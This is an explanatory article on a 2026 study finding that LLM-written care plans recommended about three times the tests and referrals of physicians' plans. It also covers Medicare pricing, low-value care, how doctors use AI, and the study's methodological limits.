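# AI-recommended care cost three times as much as physicians' plans: the October 2026 study and the evidence around it

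## Care plans, their prices, and the AI systems that now write them

In October 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study comparing the care that AI systems recommended with the care that physicians had planned for the same patients. Across 200 visits, the AI plans included tests and referrals costing an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians*. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel led the study, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University was a co-author.

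The AI systems were large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Some companies sell LLMs for any use, and others build or adapt them for medicine. Both dollar figures are *recommended costs*, the price of the tests and referrals in a plan if the patient went through with all of them. No one actually spent this money.

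### From a plan to a bill

After seeing a patient, the treating physician writes a clinical note that ends with a care plan. A good plan can consist almost entirely of waiting, but plans also list any tests the patient should have, specialists to see, and medications to start or stop. The plan also covers follow-up, including when the patient should come back and what should prompt an earlier visit.

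Suppose a 45-year-old office worker has had low back pain for two weeks, since moving some furniture. The patient has no fever, weight loss, history of cancer, leg weakness or numbness, or bladder trouble, and the examination finds only sore muscles. One physician might tell the patient to keep moving, take an anti-inflammatory painkiller and come back in a month if the pain persists. Another might add an MRI of the lower spine, a panel of blood tests and a referral to a spine specialist. The recommended cost of the shorter plan is zero because it contains no tests or referrals, though the visit and the pills still cost money.

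The longer plan requires a lot of paperwork. The physician orders the scan in the electronic record and gives a diagnosis as the reason. The insurer may require approval first. If the patient goes to the appointment, the imaging center does the scan, a radiologist reads it, and billing staff assign the work a code from a standard national list. They send the insurer a claim with that code and the diagnosis, and the insurer pays its rate for the code, less the patient's share. Blood tests go through much the same process at a laboratory. A referral costs nothing until the patient sees the specialist, who bills for the visit and may well order more tests.

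An order can lapse at several of these points, because an insurer may refuse to cover it or the patient may not show up. Each completed order generates a separate payment. This is called fee-for-service, and the USC Schaeffer Center describes it as still the dominant payment model in American health care.

### Medicare's rates as a common price list

Different payers pay different amounts for the same code. Researchers comparing two care plans therefore need to price both from the same list, so that any difference in the totals comes from what the plans contain. In the United States, they usually use the rates paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Medicare publishes a rate for each code and revises the rates every year, and its list covers most of what a physician is likely to order.

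For most physicians' services, Medicare gives each code a number of "relative value units" in three parts: one for the clinician's work, one for the running costs of a practice and one for malpractice insurance. It adjusts each part for local costs, adds them up and multiplies by a dollar amount known as the conversion factor:

payment = [(work units × local work index) + (practice units × local practice index) + (malpractice units × local malpractice index)] × conversion factor

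In 2026 the conversion factor is about $33.40 for most clinicians, so a service worth five units pays about $167 in an area with average costs. Laboratory tests have their own list of flat prices, with a complete blood count at about $8 and a standard metabolic panel at about $11. At these rates, the longer back-pain plan comes to a few hundred dollars, nearly all of it for the scan and the specialist. Adding several blood tests to a plan can therefore raise its price less than adding one scan.

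Medicare sets its rates by regulation, while private insurers negotiate theirs with each hospital and physician group and generally pay more. They often pay around twice the Medicare rate or higher for hospital services. The markup on physicians' services tends to be smaller, and private insurers may pay less than Medicare for routine laboratory tests. Because the markups are uneven, switching from Medicare to private prices changes the cost ratio between two care plans by an amount that depends on how much of each plan is scans, visits or blood work. A uniform markup would widen the dollar gap between the plans without changing the ratio.

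The amount a patient pays is different again and depends on their insurance. A Medicare patient who has met the annual deductible generally owes 20% of the rate for a scan or a specialist's visit, and nothing for most laboratory tests. Someone whose private policy has a high deductible may owe the whole negotiated price of the scan, and a person without insurance is charged the hospital's list price or its discounted cash price, if it has one. The $314 figure is therefore reasonable for comparing plans but a poor estimate of what any patient would be billed.

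### Low-value care and defensive medicine

*Low-value care* is care whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify its harms and cost. A price list doesn't show which care is low-value. The office worker's MRI is a standard example. Back pain like this usually eases within weeks with or without treatment, and scans of middle-aged people with no pain commonly show bulging discs. The scan is quite likely to find something but unlikely to improve the treatment, and the finding may lead to injections or surgery. American guidelines advise against routine imaging in this situation.

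The word "expected" in that definition means that the judgment rests on what the physician could have known at the time. The office worker's scan would still have been low-value if it had revealed an early tumor, and a clean scan in a patient with a history of cancer may have been well worth doing.

*Defensive medicine* means tests or treatment that a clinician orders mainly for protection against blame or a lawsuit. It overlaps a lot with low-value care, which is probably why people confuse the two. The office worker's scan is low-value whatever the reason for ordering it. It is also defensive if the physician orders it because a colleague was sued over a missed tumor, but not if the physician orders it only because the patient asked or because the clinic's order form already has that box ticked.

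Now suppose the office worker also reports new numbness in the groin and difficulty passing urine. Something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, and delay can do permanent damage. The patient would badly need an urgent scan, even if the physician ordered it only to guard against a lawsuit.

In the Stanford Health Policy article, Aran warned of "defensive medicine at scale" unless AI systems learn to recognize what is enough. The term does not strictly fit, since an LLM has no license to lose and no malpractice insurer, but it describes a pattern of orders that resembles a nervous doctor's. The price of those orders does not show whether they are low-value, because extra care may be waste or may be care that the physician should have ordered and did not.

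### Who asks an LLM for medical advice

The effect of AI recommendations on spending depends on who receives them. A doctor can ask an LLM for advice and then decide what to order. A patient can ask a chatbot at home. A system can also act without a clinician deciding the individual case.

Doctors' use of AI is the best documented. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them between January 15 and February 2, 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA survey finds rapid growth in physician AI adoption*. In the AMA's *Physician AI sentiment report*, 81% of respondents reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice, and the share reporting no use fell from 34% in 2024 to 19%. The AMA's headline, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, slightly overstates this result, because the 81% covers awareness as well as use.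 Participation was voluntary, and "AI" in such a survey includes software that drafts notes or handles paperwork. Still, the most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, which is close to asking for clinical advice.

Usage logs give a more reliable count. On October 15, 2026, *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes as the first of its size. The study concerns OpenEvidence, a web-based tool for clinicians (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Users type a question in ordinary language, with details of a patient's case if needed, and get an answer with references. LLMs write the answers, though the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, prefers to call the product a search engine.

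The researchers used the records of 952,008 US clinicians whose credentials the company had verified, covering January 2024 to June 2026. They compared the physicians among them with the national physician workforce and used an LLM to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose and topic. The main numbers below come from Harvard Medical School's account, Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) and Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026).

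| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians among the users | 556,200 (58.4%) |
| Questions, all clinicians | about 271 million |
| Questions from physicians | 172.1 million (63.5%) |
| Monthly active users | 355 in January 2024; 703,265 in June 2026 |
| Questions per active user per month | 18 at the start; nearly 40 at the end |
| Physicians' questions on treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Physicians' questions on drug information | 14.1% |
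| Physicians' questions on diagnosis | 13.9% |
| Questions outside the clinician's own field | 35% to 88%, depending on specialty |

The growth is fast even for software. Jena contrasted it with electronic health records, which doctors adopted slowly until government regulation pushed them. About 90% of users return from one month to the next, according to Jeannot (2026) in *OpenEvidence*. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients and write orders much as doctors do, were the heaviest users, with 44.5 questions per active month compared with 37.1 for physicians. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Oncologists, internists and family doctors used it more than average, and radiologists, orthopedists and ophthalmologists used it much less.

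The row on treatment and management is the most relevant to cost. A third of physicians' questions bear directly on what goes into a care plan, while diagnosis, the subject of most published tests of medical AI, accounts for about one in seven. Jeannot concludes that it remains largely unknown how reliable these tools are at choosing a treatment or a dose, which is what doctors mostly want from them.

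The share of questions from outside the clinician's own field is perhaps less alarming than it sounds. Emergency medicine has the highest share, and an emergency physician who looks up a heart drug is asking about a cardiologist's subject in order to treat their own patient. Jeannot's worry still applies, because a doctor dealing with an unfamiliar subject is less able to spot a wrong answer and so more likely to follow it.

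The study describes only use, which limits what it can show about cost. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were accurate, whether doctors changed their orders after reading them, or what happened to the patients. The study covers one platform in one country, so it leaves out questions that doctors put to ChatGPT. Three authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses its content to the company.

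OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its tool daily, and the AMA repeats that figure, but the logs suggest that 40% is the share who use it monthly. If physicians made up the same share of users in June 2026 as over the whole period, about 410,000 of them used the tool at some point that month, and the US has roughly a million practicing physicians.

In all of these uses, a doctor reads the AI's answer and decides what to do. Lawyers call that doctor a learned intermediary, meaning a qualified clinician who stands between a recommendation and the patient.

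A patient using a chatbot has no such person at hand, at least at first. About one in four US adults has used AI for health information or advice, and 59% of recent users did so before seeing a doctor, according to a late 2025 West Health–Gallup survey described in epocrates' *Millions of Americans now turn to AI for health advice* (2026). Patients cannot order an MRI through the chatbot, but they can arrive at an appointment asking for one. Jeffries's *'That's what ChatGPT told me'* (2026) reports that hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are already adapting to visits that start this way. Chatbot use could raise spending through such requests, or lower it when a reassuring answer keeps someone at home.

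Doctors and politicians disagree about how much weight such advice deserves. In October 2026, the AMA and five specialty societies objected to the portrayal of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) covers the exchange.

Systems that act alone are still rare. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) noted in January that Utah had just begun to pilot AI-supported prescribing, which raised questions about liability and how an algorithm's recommendation fits with a clinician's judgment. Prescribing covers medications, not the tests and referrals that make up the $314.

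## How the study compared AI systems with treating physicians

Aran's team took 200 notes that physicians had written about real visits, gave each AI system the information about the patient and asked it for a care plan. The team then had other LLMs extract the orders from the AI and physician plans, and put a Medicare price on every test and referral. The study did not change any patient's care, and the treating physicians never saw what the AI systems suggested.

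*NEJM AI* belongs to the group that publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Aran was once a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, where Goldhaber-Fiebert is a professor of health policy. According to Stanford Health Policy, no one had systematically measured the cost of AI-recommended care before.

The design's best feature is that it compares each AI plan with a physician's plan for the same patient, so a batch of unusually sick patients would not by itself make the AI systems look expensive. The 24 systems and 200 notes gave the researchers at least 4,800 AI plans, but these covered only 200 patients. The researchers could not have learned more about how physicians behave by adding more AI systems.

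### Two hundred notes from a public website

The notes came from MTSamples, which TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes as a public collection of notes from practicing clinicians. The website provides sample reports, mainly for people learning medical transcription, which means typing up what doctors dictate. Users contributed the reports, with names and other identifying details removed. The researchers chose 200 notes from outpatient clinics and emergency departments.

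Public notes make the study easier for outsiders to repeat, because anyone can download MTSamples and run a new AI system on it, whereas hospitals guard their records closely. But the notes are on the site because someone thought they made useful examples, so they aren't a random sample of American medical practice. It would therefore be a mistake to make a forecast by multiplying the study's cost gap by the number of doctor's visits in the United States.

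Much of the MTSamples collection is also years older than the AI systems in the study. De-identification normally removes exact dates, so readers cannot look up when a visit took place, but a copy of about 5,000 of the reports has circulated among machine-learning researchers since around 2018. To some extent, then, the researchers were comparing current AI with past medical practice.

It's hard to say whether using old notes widened or narrowed the cost gap. The AI systems often added a hemoglobin A1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the previous few months. The American Diabetes Association first recommended it for diagnosing diabetes in 2010, so a physician who left it out of a plan in 2008 was following the standards of the day. Cases like this would exaggerate the gap. Other standards now call for less testing. In 2012, American specialty societies began publishing lists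 of tests that doctors should usually skip, including early scans for ordinary back pain. An older plan may include a scan that a physician today would leave out, which would shrink the gap. Inflation doesn't affect the comparison, because the researchers priced both sets of plans at 2026 rates.

The AI systems may also have seen the notes before, because developers train LLMs on huge amounts of web text and MTSamples has been online for years. In most tests of AI, this sort of leak raises the system's score, because it can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Here the leaked answer would be the physician's own plan, and a system that had memorized it would tend to recommend similar, and so cheaper, care. Any effect from training data would therefore probably make the measured cost gap too small. I would not expect much of an effect either way, as LLMs rarely memorize a single obscure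 document in detail.

### What the AI systems read and what the physicians knew

Clinical notes usually start with the patient's story, followed by the examination and any test results, the physician's assessment of what is wrong, and finally the plan. For a fair comparison, the researchers had to hide the plan from the AI systems. TechTarget writes that each system "received the notes", but Stanford Health Policy says more exactly that each one reviewed the patient's "presenting information" and then wrote its own plan.

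Neither account specifies where the presenting information stopped, which could affect the result considerably. In the case of the office worker with back pain, if the text given to the AI system ended after the examination, the system had to infer that the trouble was a strained muscle, and it might reasonably recommend tests to rule out something worse. If the text also included the physician's assessment, "muscle strain", the system had much less reason to recommend a scan. Other parts of a note can also hint at the plan, for instance where the physician mentions having discussed physical therapy with the patient. Like memorized notes, such hints would tend to make the AI plan more similar to the physician's.

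Emergency notes are harder to compare because much of the testing happens before the physician writes the plan. Someone who arrives with chest pain may have a heart tracing, blood tests and a chest X-ray within the first hour or two. If the results are normal, the written plan may be just to go home and see the family doctor. Counting only the orders in that plan would miss the tests that made it safe to send the patient home. The comparison would be even more skewed if the AI system had not seen the results, because it would have to request the same tests and only its plan would include their cost. To avoid this, researchers have to either count tests from the whole note on the physician's side, or show the AI system the results and count only new orders on both sides.

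Even with a perfectly divided note, the physician had more information than the AI system. The physician had observed, examined and questioned the patient, while the system had only a page of text and no way to ask for more. Physicians don't write down everything that reassures them, so the system may have faced more uncertainty, and ordering more tests is a sensible response to uncertainty.

The note may also have helped the AI system. A physician who has decided against a scan will often record the findings that justify the decision, such as normal strength in both legs and no loss of feeling, and a reader who follows that reasoning should end up with a similar plan. Such selective writing would narrow the cost gap, while reassurance missing from the note would widen it, and the study's design can't separate the two effects.

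The published summaries describe no comparison group of physicians who worked from the same trimmed notes without having met the patients. The cost gap therefore combines the difference between AI and physicians with the difference between reading about a patient and seeing one. Pricing the plans of such a group could have separated the two. If those plans had also come to around $300 a visit, the gap would have come from working from a note, whereas a figure around $100 would have meant it came from the AI systems.

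In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, so they could check the plans against firmer evidence than a doctor's opinion. The study addressed a different question from the October 2026 study, because its AI advised health workers instead of writing plans alone, but its judges had firsthand knowledge of the patients.

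### Which systems, and what the researchers asked them

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose AI systems and four specialized medical ones (Yesil, 2026, *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*), which is why Stanford Health Policy counts 24 systems and TechTarget counts 20. The $314 average covers only the 20 general-purpose systems, although Stanford Health Policy's summary reads as if it covered all 24. The difference hardly affects the main finding, because the medical systems' plans also cost roughly three times as much as the physicians'.

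None of these accounts names the systems, which makes the result harder to apply, because the system with the most expensive recommendations proposed care costing nearly three times as much as the system with the cheapest. A hospital choosing a product would care more about that product's figure than about the average of 20. Even names may not be enough, because developers can change a system without renaming it. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, faced this problem when they audited the mental health treatments that 41 LLMs recommend. Only five of the 41 came in a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed. For the others, they recorded the model name returned with each response, and a technical fingerprint where the developer supplied one.

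The wording of the request also matters. Asking an LLM "What medications would you recommend?" implies that there should be some. Flathers and colleagues instead asked whether there were any medications the LLM would recommend, so that "no" was a natural answer. They also asked an open question, "What would you recommend for this patient?", which the LLM could answer with "nothing".

Aran's team asked the AI systems for a plan, which may have led them to list more items, especially if the prompt had separate headings for tests, referrals and medications. The public summaries do not reproduce the prompt, so the size of this effect is unclear. The wording did make a difference, because the recommended cost fell when the researchers urged the systems to save money. The $314 is therefore best understood as the cost of what these systems recommend when asked in one particular way.

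The cost study also reflects one kind of user, because the AI systems were responding to text in a physician's vocabulary. When Flathers and colleagues presented the same cases in the words of a clinician, a relative or the patient, many LLMs gave the clinician something like a specialist's consultation and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. The cost study is therefore more informative about doctors who paste a note into a chatbot than about patients who describe their symptoms at home.

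### Turning prose into a list of orders

Before pricing a plan, someone has to decide which parts of it are orders, because neither physicians' notes nor AI plans are written as lists of billable items. A physician may write "CBC, f/u 2 wks", meaning a complete blood count and a return visit in two weeks. An LLM may write several paragraphs on what to do now, what to do later and what to consider if the patient gets worse.

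Aran's team used LLMs, which TechTarget describes as independent, to pick out the orders in each plan. Using separate LLMs is sensible, since a system might assess its own writing poorly. Applying the same method to both sets of plans is also better than having people read one set and software read the other, but it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. An LLM may pick out orders more accurately from another LLM's full sentences than from a physician's abbreviations.

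Researchers usually check this kind of extraction against human readers, using two measures. *Precision* is the share of extracted items that really are orders, and *recall* is the share of real orders that the software found. Many studies combine them into a single score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for each task its researchers gave to an LLM judge, including the extraction of diagnoses. Software that found 80 of 100 real orders and added 20 false ones, for example, would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.8.

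Flathers and colleagues compared four candidate LLMs before choosing one, tested their instructions on responses they had set aside, and then froze the wording. Two people independently coded each response in a sample of 300. They could see which treatments the LLM had identified but not whether it had classed them as recommended, and they could list any it had missed.

The summaries of the cost study do not describe how Aran's team checked the software's extraction of orders. Judging the cost gap would require knowing what share of orders, weighted by price, the software found in the physicians' notes and in the AI plans. The ratio of 3.2 would be unaffected if the two shares were equal, but too high if the share was lower for the physicians' notes.

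Conditional advice probably causes more trouble than missed abbreviations. "Order an MRI if the pain has not improved in six weeks" is good advice for the office worker, but most such patients will never need the scan. Counting the advice as an order therefore adds the full price of an MRI that probably won't happen, while ignoring it leaves out the scans that some patients will need. Flathers and colleagues counted conditional recommendations, which suited their purpose of finding out what LLMs suggest. In a cost study, the same rule would inflate the total for whichever side gives more conditional advice. That may well be the AI systems, since a physician who expects to see the patient again can leave the next step for the next visit.

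### Orders that never reached the note

Extraction finds only what is in the text. Physicians place orders through a separate part of the record system, and they sometimes order a blood test without mentioning it in the note. The physician's plan then looks cheaper than the care the patient received. An AI system has no separate place to enter orders, so everything it recommends is in its plan.

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compares LLMs working in English and in Polish, addresses a similar problem. A plan that leaves out a necessary test looks cheap because it is incomplete, so the researchers calculated the cost of each LLM's suggested tests only for plausible diagnoses where those tests had received a perfect score. Aran's team could not easily do the same for the physicians, because a note with no tests in it may be an incomplete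 record or a complete record of a decision to wait.

Hospital records would help because researchers could use them to check a note against the orders, though such records are harder to share than MTSamples. A UCSF (2024) team tested ChatGPT on emergency care using the hospital's own visit records, which include the staff's decisions.

The finding that AI systems recommended more care is much more secure than the finding that they recommended three times as much. For the physicians' true average to equal the AI systems' $314, the notes would have to omit about 69% of the value of everything the physicians ordered, which seems very unlikely. A smaller error could still change the ratio a good deal, especially in combination with conditional advice. If, for illustration, the notes left out a fifth of the value of the physicians' orders, and a quarter of the AI total came from conditional tests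 that patients would never need, the physicians' average would rise to about $121 and the AI average would fall to about $236. The AI plans would then cost 1.9 times as much instead of 3.2.

### Putting a price on each plan

The researchers added up the Medicare rates for the orders in each plan and averaged the totals over the visits. The ratio of 3.2 is the AI average divided by the physicians' average, and it does not describe a typical visit. In about two-thirds of visits the physician ordered no tests, and if there was also no referral, the physician's plan cost nothing. A ratio can't be calculated for those visits because it would mean dividing by zero, so it has to be calculated from the averages. A few expensive plans can also change an average a lot when many of the others cost nothing.

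Some orders have to be interpreted before they can be priced. "Imaging of the abdomen" could mean an ultrasound or a CT scan, which have different codes and quite different rates. A list of sodium, potassium and creatinine might be three separate tests or part of one $11 panel. The blood tests are too cheap for this choice to matter much, but consistently reading vague imaging requests as the more expensive scan could noticeably raise the total cost.

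A referral is harder to price. The natural figure is the rate for a single specialist visit, which leaves out anything the specialist then orders. Since the AI systems made more referrals than the physicians, leaving out those later costs would make the measured gap too small. The single-visit rate also leaves out savings, such as when an early specialist visit prevents a hospital stay.

*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) confirms that the ratio of 3.2 leaves out medications. The AI systems recommended more new medications than the physicians did, so including them would have widened the dollar gap. The effect on the ratio would depend on the drugs, because a month of a common generic costs a few dollars and some newer drugs cost thousands.

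### A difference in recommendations

The study's design can show whether these AI systems, given a written description of a patient, recommend more tests and referrals than the treating physician recorded. It suits this fairly narrow question well because it pairs the AI and physician plans for each patient and prices them from one list. The gap is also so large that it is hard to attribute to any one of the flaws above.

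The plan in each note is one doctor's judgment and not necessarily the correct one. Another doctor might have ordered more or less for the same patient. If several physicians had written plans for each visit, the researchers could have checked whether the AI systems' recommendations fell outside the normal range of medical opinion or resembled those of more cautious physicians. The study also has no information on what happened to the patients afterward.

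The researchers did not observe anyone acting on the AI's advice. As Yesil points out, they worked from historical notes and had no data on bills or health outcomes. To measure the effect on spending, they would need to give an AI system to some doctors but not others, preferably at random, and then compare their patients' orders, claims and health.

The researchers' conclusion mostly stays within these limits. In the passage TechTarget quotes, they argue that "the clinician who has seen the patient must ultimately decide what is ordered" and that using the systems without such a clinician "could carry the full excess we measured". The word "could" matters because some orders would lapse before anyone paid for them.

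## What the AI plans added and what it cost

All 24 AI systems recommended more expensive care than the treating physicians had planned. The 20 general-purpose systems' plans cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Yesil puts the average gap at $216, although the rounded averages differ by $217.

Individual systems averaged from $209 to $599 a visit, or from a little over twice to more than six times the physicians' average. Without the $599 system, the other 19 general-purpose systems would still average about $299, or 3.1 times the physicians' figure.

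The agreement among the systems is weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be, because they all wrote plans for the same 200 patients. The public summaries give no confidence intervals, which would indicate how far the averages might shift with a different sample of patients. A rough calculation gives an idea of the likely size:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of visits)

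A standard deviation of $200 in the cost of the physicians' plans is plausible when most plans contain no tests and a few contain several hundred dollars' worth. The standard error would then be about $14, and a 95% confidence interval for the physicians' average would run from about $69 to $125. The AI average is still 2.5 times the top of that range. With only 200 visits, the ratio of 3.2 could easily be off by 0.5 or more, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

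### Medical systems were no cheaper

The four medical systems recommended care costing 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians' plans, according to Yesil. That is roughly $262 to $340 a visit, well within the range for the general-purpose systems, which included the systems with the lowest and highest recommended care costs in the study.

Stanford Health Policy describes the medical systems as no more restrained than the general-purpose chatbots, but four systems are too few to prove that specialization makes no difference. Systems built for medicine can also differ in ways that might affect their recommendations. One developer may train an LLM further on medical text, while another connects an ordinary LLM to a library of journal articles.

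Still, a clinic can't assume that a product sold for medical use will recommend less care. The choice of system seems to matter more than the category. The general-purpose system with the most expensive plans recommended $390 more care per visit than the one with the cheapest plans, which is more than the average gap between AI and physicians.

### Tests and referrals contributed about equally

The AI plans included $176 of diagnostic tests per visit, compared with $71 in the physicians' plans, according to TechTarget. The referral row below shows the rest of each total, assuming the researchers priced only tests and referrals.

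| Part of the plan | AI systems | Physicians | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $176 | $71 | $105 | 2.5 |
| Referrals (derived) | $138 | $26 | $112 | 5.3 |
| Total | $314 | $97 | $217 | 3.2 |

Yesil gives the differences as $105 for tests and $111 for referrals, which matches the table to within a dollar. Tests therefore made up about 49% of the $216 gap and referrals about 51%, so the gap doesn't include any drug prices.

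The referrals grew from a much smaller base. If a first visit to a specialist costs $140, a round figure between Medicare's rates for new-patient visits of low and moderate complexity, the AI plans would contain about one referral per visit and the physicians' plans about one for every five visits. The true counts depend on the codes the researchers chose, but if every referral had the same price, the AI plans would contain about five times as many referrals whatever that price was.

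Some of the coverage blurs this split. Yesil gives the correct breakdown early in the article but attributes the whole $216 to diagnostic orders in a closing bullet point. TechTarget, in its subheading, describes AI tools as suggesting "more treatments". The systems did recommend more drugs, but the $216 covers only tests and specialists' opinions, not treatment. Any treatment that followed would add to the cost.

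### Testing patients whose physicians ordered no tests

The physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, or 133 of the 200. The AI systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system, according to TechTarget. That is about 60 to 105 visits.

Based on the percentages, every AI system added tests in many of the 133 visits where the physician had ordered none, but each also left 28 to 73 of those patients untested, depending on the system. Stanford Health Policy describes the same result more broadly, writing that "in those visits every AI system recommended testing", which could easily be misread to mean that every system wanted tests for all 133 patients.

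Yesil writes that the contrast was sharpest in "low-acuity encounters", meaning visits for less serious problems. That is a reasonable guess about most of the 133 visits, but a lack of test orders doesn't establish that a problem was minor, because an emergency physician may already have had the results when writing the plan.

The extra testing cost could have come from testing more patients or from ordering more expensive tests for each one. A simple formula separates the two:

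average testing cost = share of visits with tests × average cost when there are tests

The physicians ordered tests in 33.5% of visits, so their average of $71 across all visits means about $212 per visit with tests. If the AI systems ordered tests whenever the physician did, and a typical system added tests in 62% of the remaining visits (the midpoint of the reported range), the AI plans would include tests in about 75% of visits, at an average of $235 per visit with tests.

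On these assumptions, the share of patients with tests more than doubled, while the cost per tested patient rose by only about 11%. If an AI system sometimes skipped tests that the physician had ordered, the share would be lower and the cost per tested patient higher. Still, the general pattern fits TechTarget's description that the AI testing was concentrated in visits where the physician ordered no tests.

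Stanford Health Policy goes further and calls these visits the biggest driver of the cost gap. Goldhaber-Fiebert likewise said that following the systems' advice would add cost mainly because the systems suggested tests where physicians had ordered none. This explains the extra testing well, but testing accounts for only $105 of the $216 gap. Even if all of it came from those 133 visits, it would explain slightly less than half of the gap.

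Referrals make up the rest of the gap, but the public accounts include much less detail about them. The accounts do not show which specialists the systems favored, or whether the extra referrals came from the same visits as the extra tests. If the referrals and tests did overlap, the 133 visits could still be responsible for most of the gap through both combined.

### The routine blood tests

The systems often proposed the same set of blood tests, which Stanford Health Policy calls a boilerplate panel. TechTarget lists five tests along with "a reflexive screening panel", which is probably a name for the five together. The prices below are approximate Medicare rates.

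| Test | What it looks for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | Anemia, signs of infection and some blood disorders, from the numbers of red cells, white cells and platelets | $8 |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel | Kidney and liver trouble, abnormal blood sugar and disturbed salt levels, from 14 measurements | $11 |
| Hemoglobin A1c | Diabetes and prediabetes, from average blood sugar over the previous few months | $10 |
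| Thyroid-stimulating hormone | An underactive thyroid, which usually raises the hormone, or an overactive one, which usually lowers it | $17 |
| Lipid panel | Raised risk of heart disease and stroke, from cholesterol and other blood fats | $13 |

A doctor might order any of these tests for a good reason. A blood count makes sense for a patient who is pale and exhausted, and a thyroid test for one who is losing weight without trying. Together, though, the tests amount to a general health check. The A1c and lipid tests screen for conditions that develop over years, so they seldom explain why someone came to the clinic this week. Clinical guidelines do, however, support some of the added tests.

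All five together cost $59, too little to explain the $105 difference in testing costs even if a system ordered them for all 200 patients. If it ordered all five only in those of the 133 visits where it added tests, they would add between $18 and $31 to its average cost per visit.

At least $46 of that difference, and probably much more, must therefore come from something else. The most likely sources are scans and heart tests such as echocardiograms, one of which can cost more than the whole panel. The public summaries don't break down the cost by test, so they can't confirm this. Still, the routine panel, which features prominently in the coverage, is probably better evidence of how often the systems ordered tests than of where the money went.

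If a hospital deleted the standard blood tests from every AI plan, the plans would be shorter and patients would be spared some needle sticks, but this would save at most $59 of the $314 excess.

### Medications, which the total leaves out

The AI systems recommended an average of 1.14 new medications per visit, compared with 0.59 for the physicians, according to Yesil. Over 200 visits, that is about 228 new drugs instead of 118. The ratio of 1.9 is consistent with Stanford Health Policy's "nearly twice as many".

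TechTarget reports that the AI systems recommended prescriptions and specialist referrals two to five times as often as physicians did, which looks like a different result. The range may combine two separate figures, since medications were about twice as common in the AI plans and the cost of referrals was about five times as high. The article does not explain the range, which could also describe variation among the systems.

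The same article lists medications among the reasons for the higher cost, but the $314 leaves them out.

Including drugs would probably lower the ratio, because the AI systems were less excessive with medications than with tests and referrals. For example, if every new drug cost $100, the AI average would rise to $428 and the physicians' to $156. The gap would grow from about $217 to $272, but the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.7. The ratio could rise only if the AI systems chose considerably more expensive drugs than the physicians, and the counts don't show whether they did.

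### One visit from note to price

The following patient and both plans are invented. A 38-year-old accountant has had headaches on several afternoons a week for two months, during the busiest part of the year. The pain feels like a tight band around the head. The patient has no nausea or changes in vision, and blood pressure and a neurological examination are normal.

The physician diagnoses tension headaches. The plan is to take ibuprofen when needed, keep regular sleeping hours, record the headaches in a diary and return in six weeks, or sooner if they get worse. The plan includes no tests or referrals, so its recommended cost is zero.

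An AI system reads the history and the examination. It also suspects tension headaches. It recommends the five routine blood tests "to exclude underlying causes", a referral to a neurologist and a nightly dose of amitriptyline, an older antidepressant that can prevent headaches. If the headaches persist, it recommends a brain MRI.

A second LLM then extracts the orders, and the researchers look up their prices:

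| Item in the AI plan | Recommended cost |
|---|---|
| Five blood tests | $59 |
| Neurology referral, as one specialist visit | $140 |
| Amitriptyline | not priced |
| Total without the MRI | $199 |
| MRI of the brain, if the software counts it | about $200 |

The plan therefore costs about $200 or about $400, depending on how one conditional sentence is treated. Without the MRI, the referral makes up 70% of the price, although the blood tests take up more lines in the plan.

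Without the MRI, the cost gap for this visit is $199. To see how such a visit affects the averages, suppose the study had one other patient. The physician orders a $200 scan for that patient, and the AI system orders the same scan plus the five blood tests, for a total of $259.

Across the two visits, the physicians' plans cost an average of $100 and the AI plans $229, or 2.3 times as much. The accountant's visit makes up 77% of the gap. In the other visit, where both plans include the scan, the AI plan costs only 1.3 times as much as the physician's.

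## Why the models add care, and what happened when they were told to save money

The AI systems' plans cost an average of $314 when the systems had no special instructions about money. Aran's team also tested one instruction to be cost-conscious and another to be extremely unwilling to spend money, according to TechTarget. Both made the plans cheaper, but they still cost more than the physicians' plans.

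Yesil gives the results as multiples of the physicians' average. Multiplying by $97 gives approximate dollar amounts:

| Instruction | Ratio to physicians' plans | Recommended cost per visit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about money | 3.2 | $314 | $217 |
| Cost-conscious | 2.5 | about $243 | about $146 |
| Extremely thrifty | 1.4 | about $136 | about $39 |

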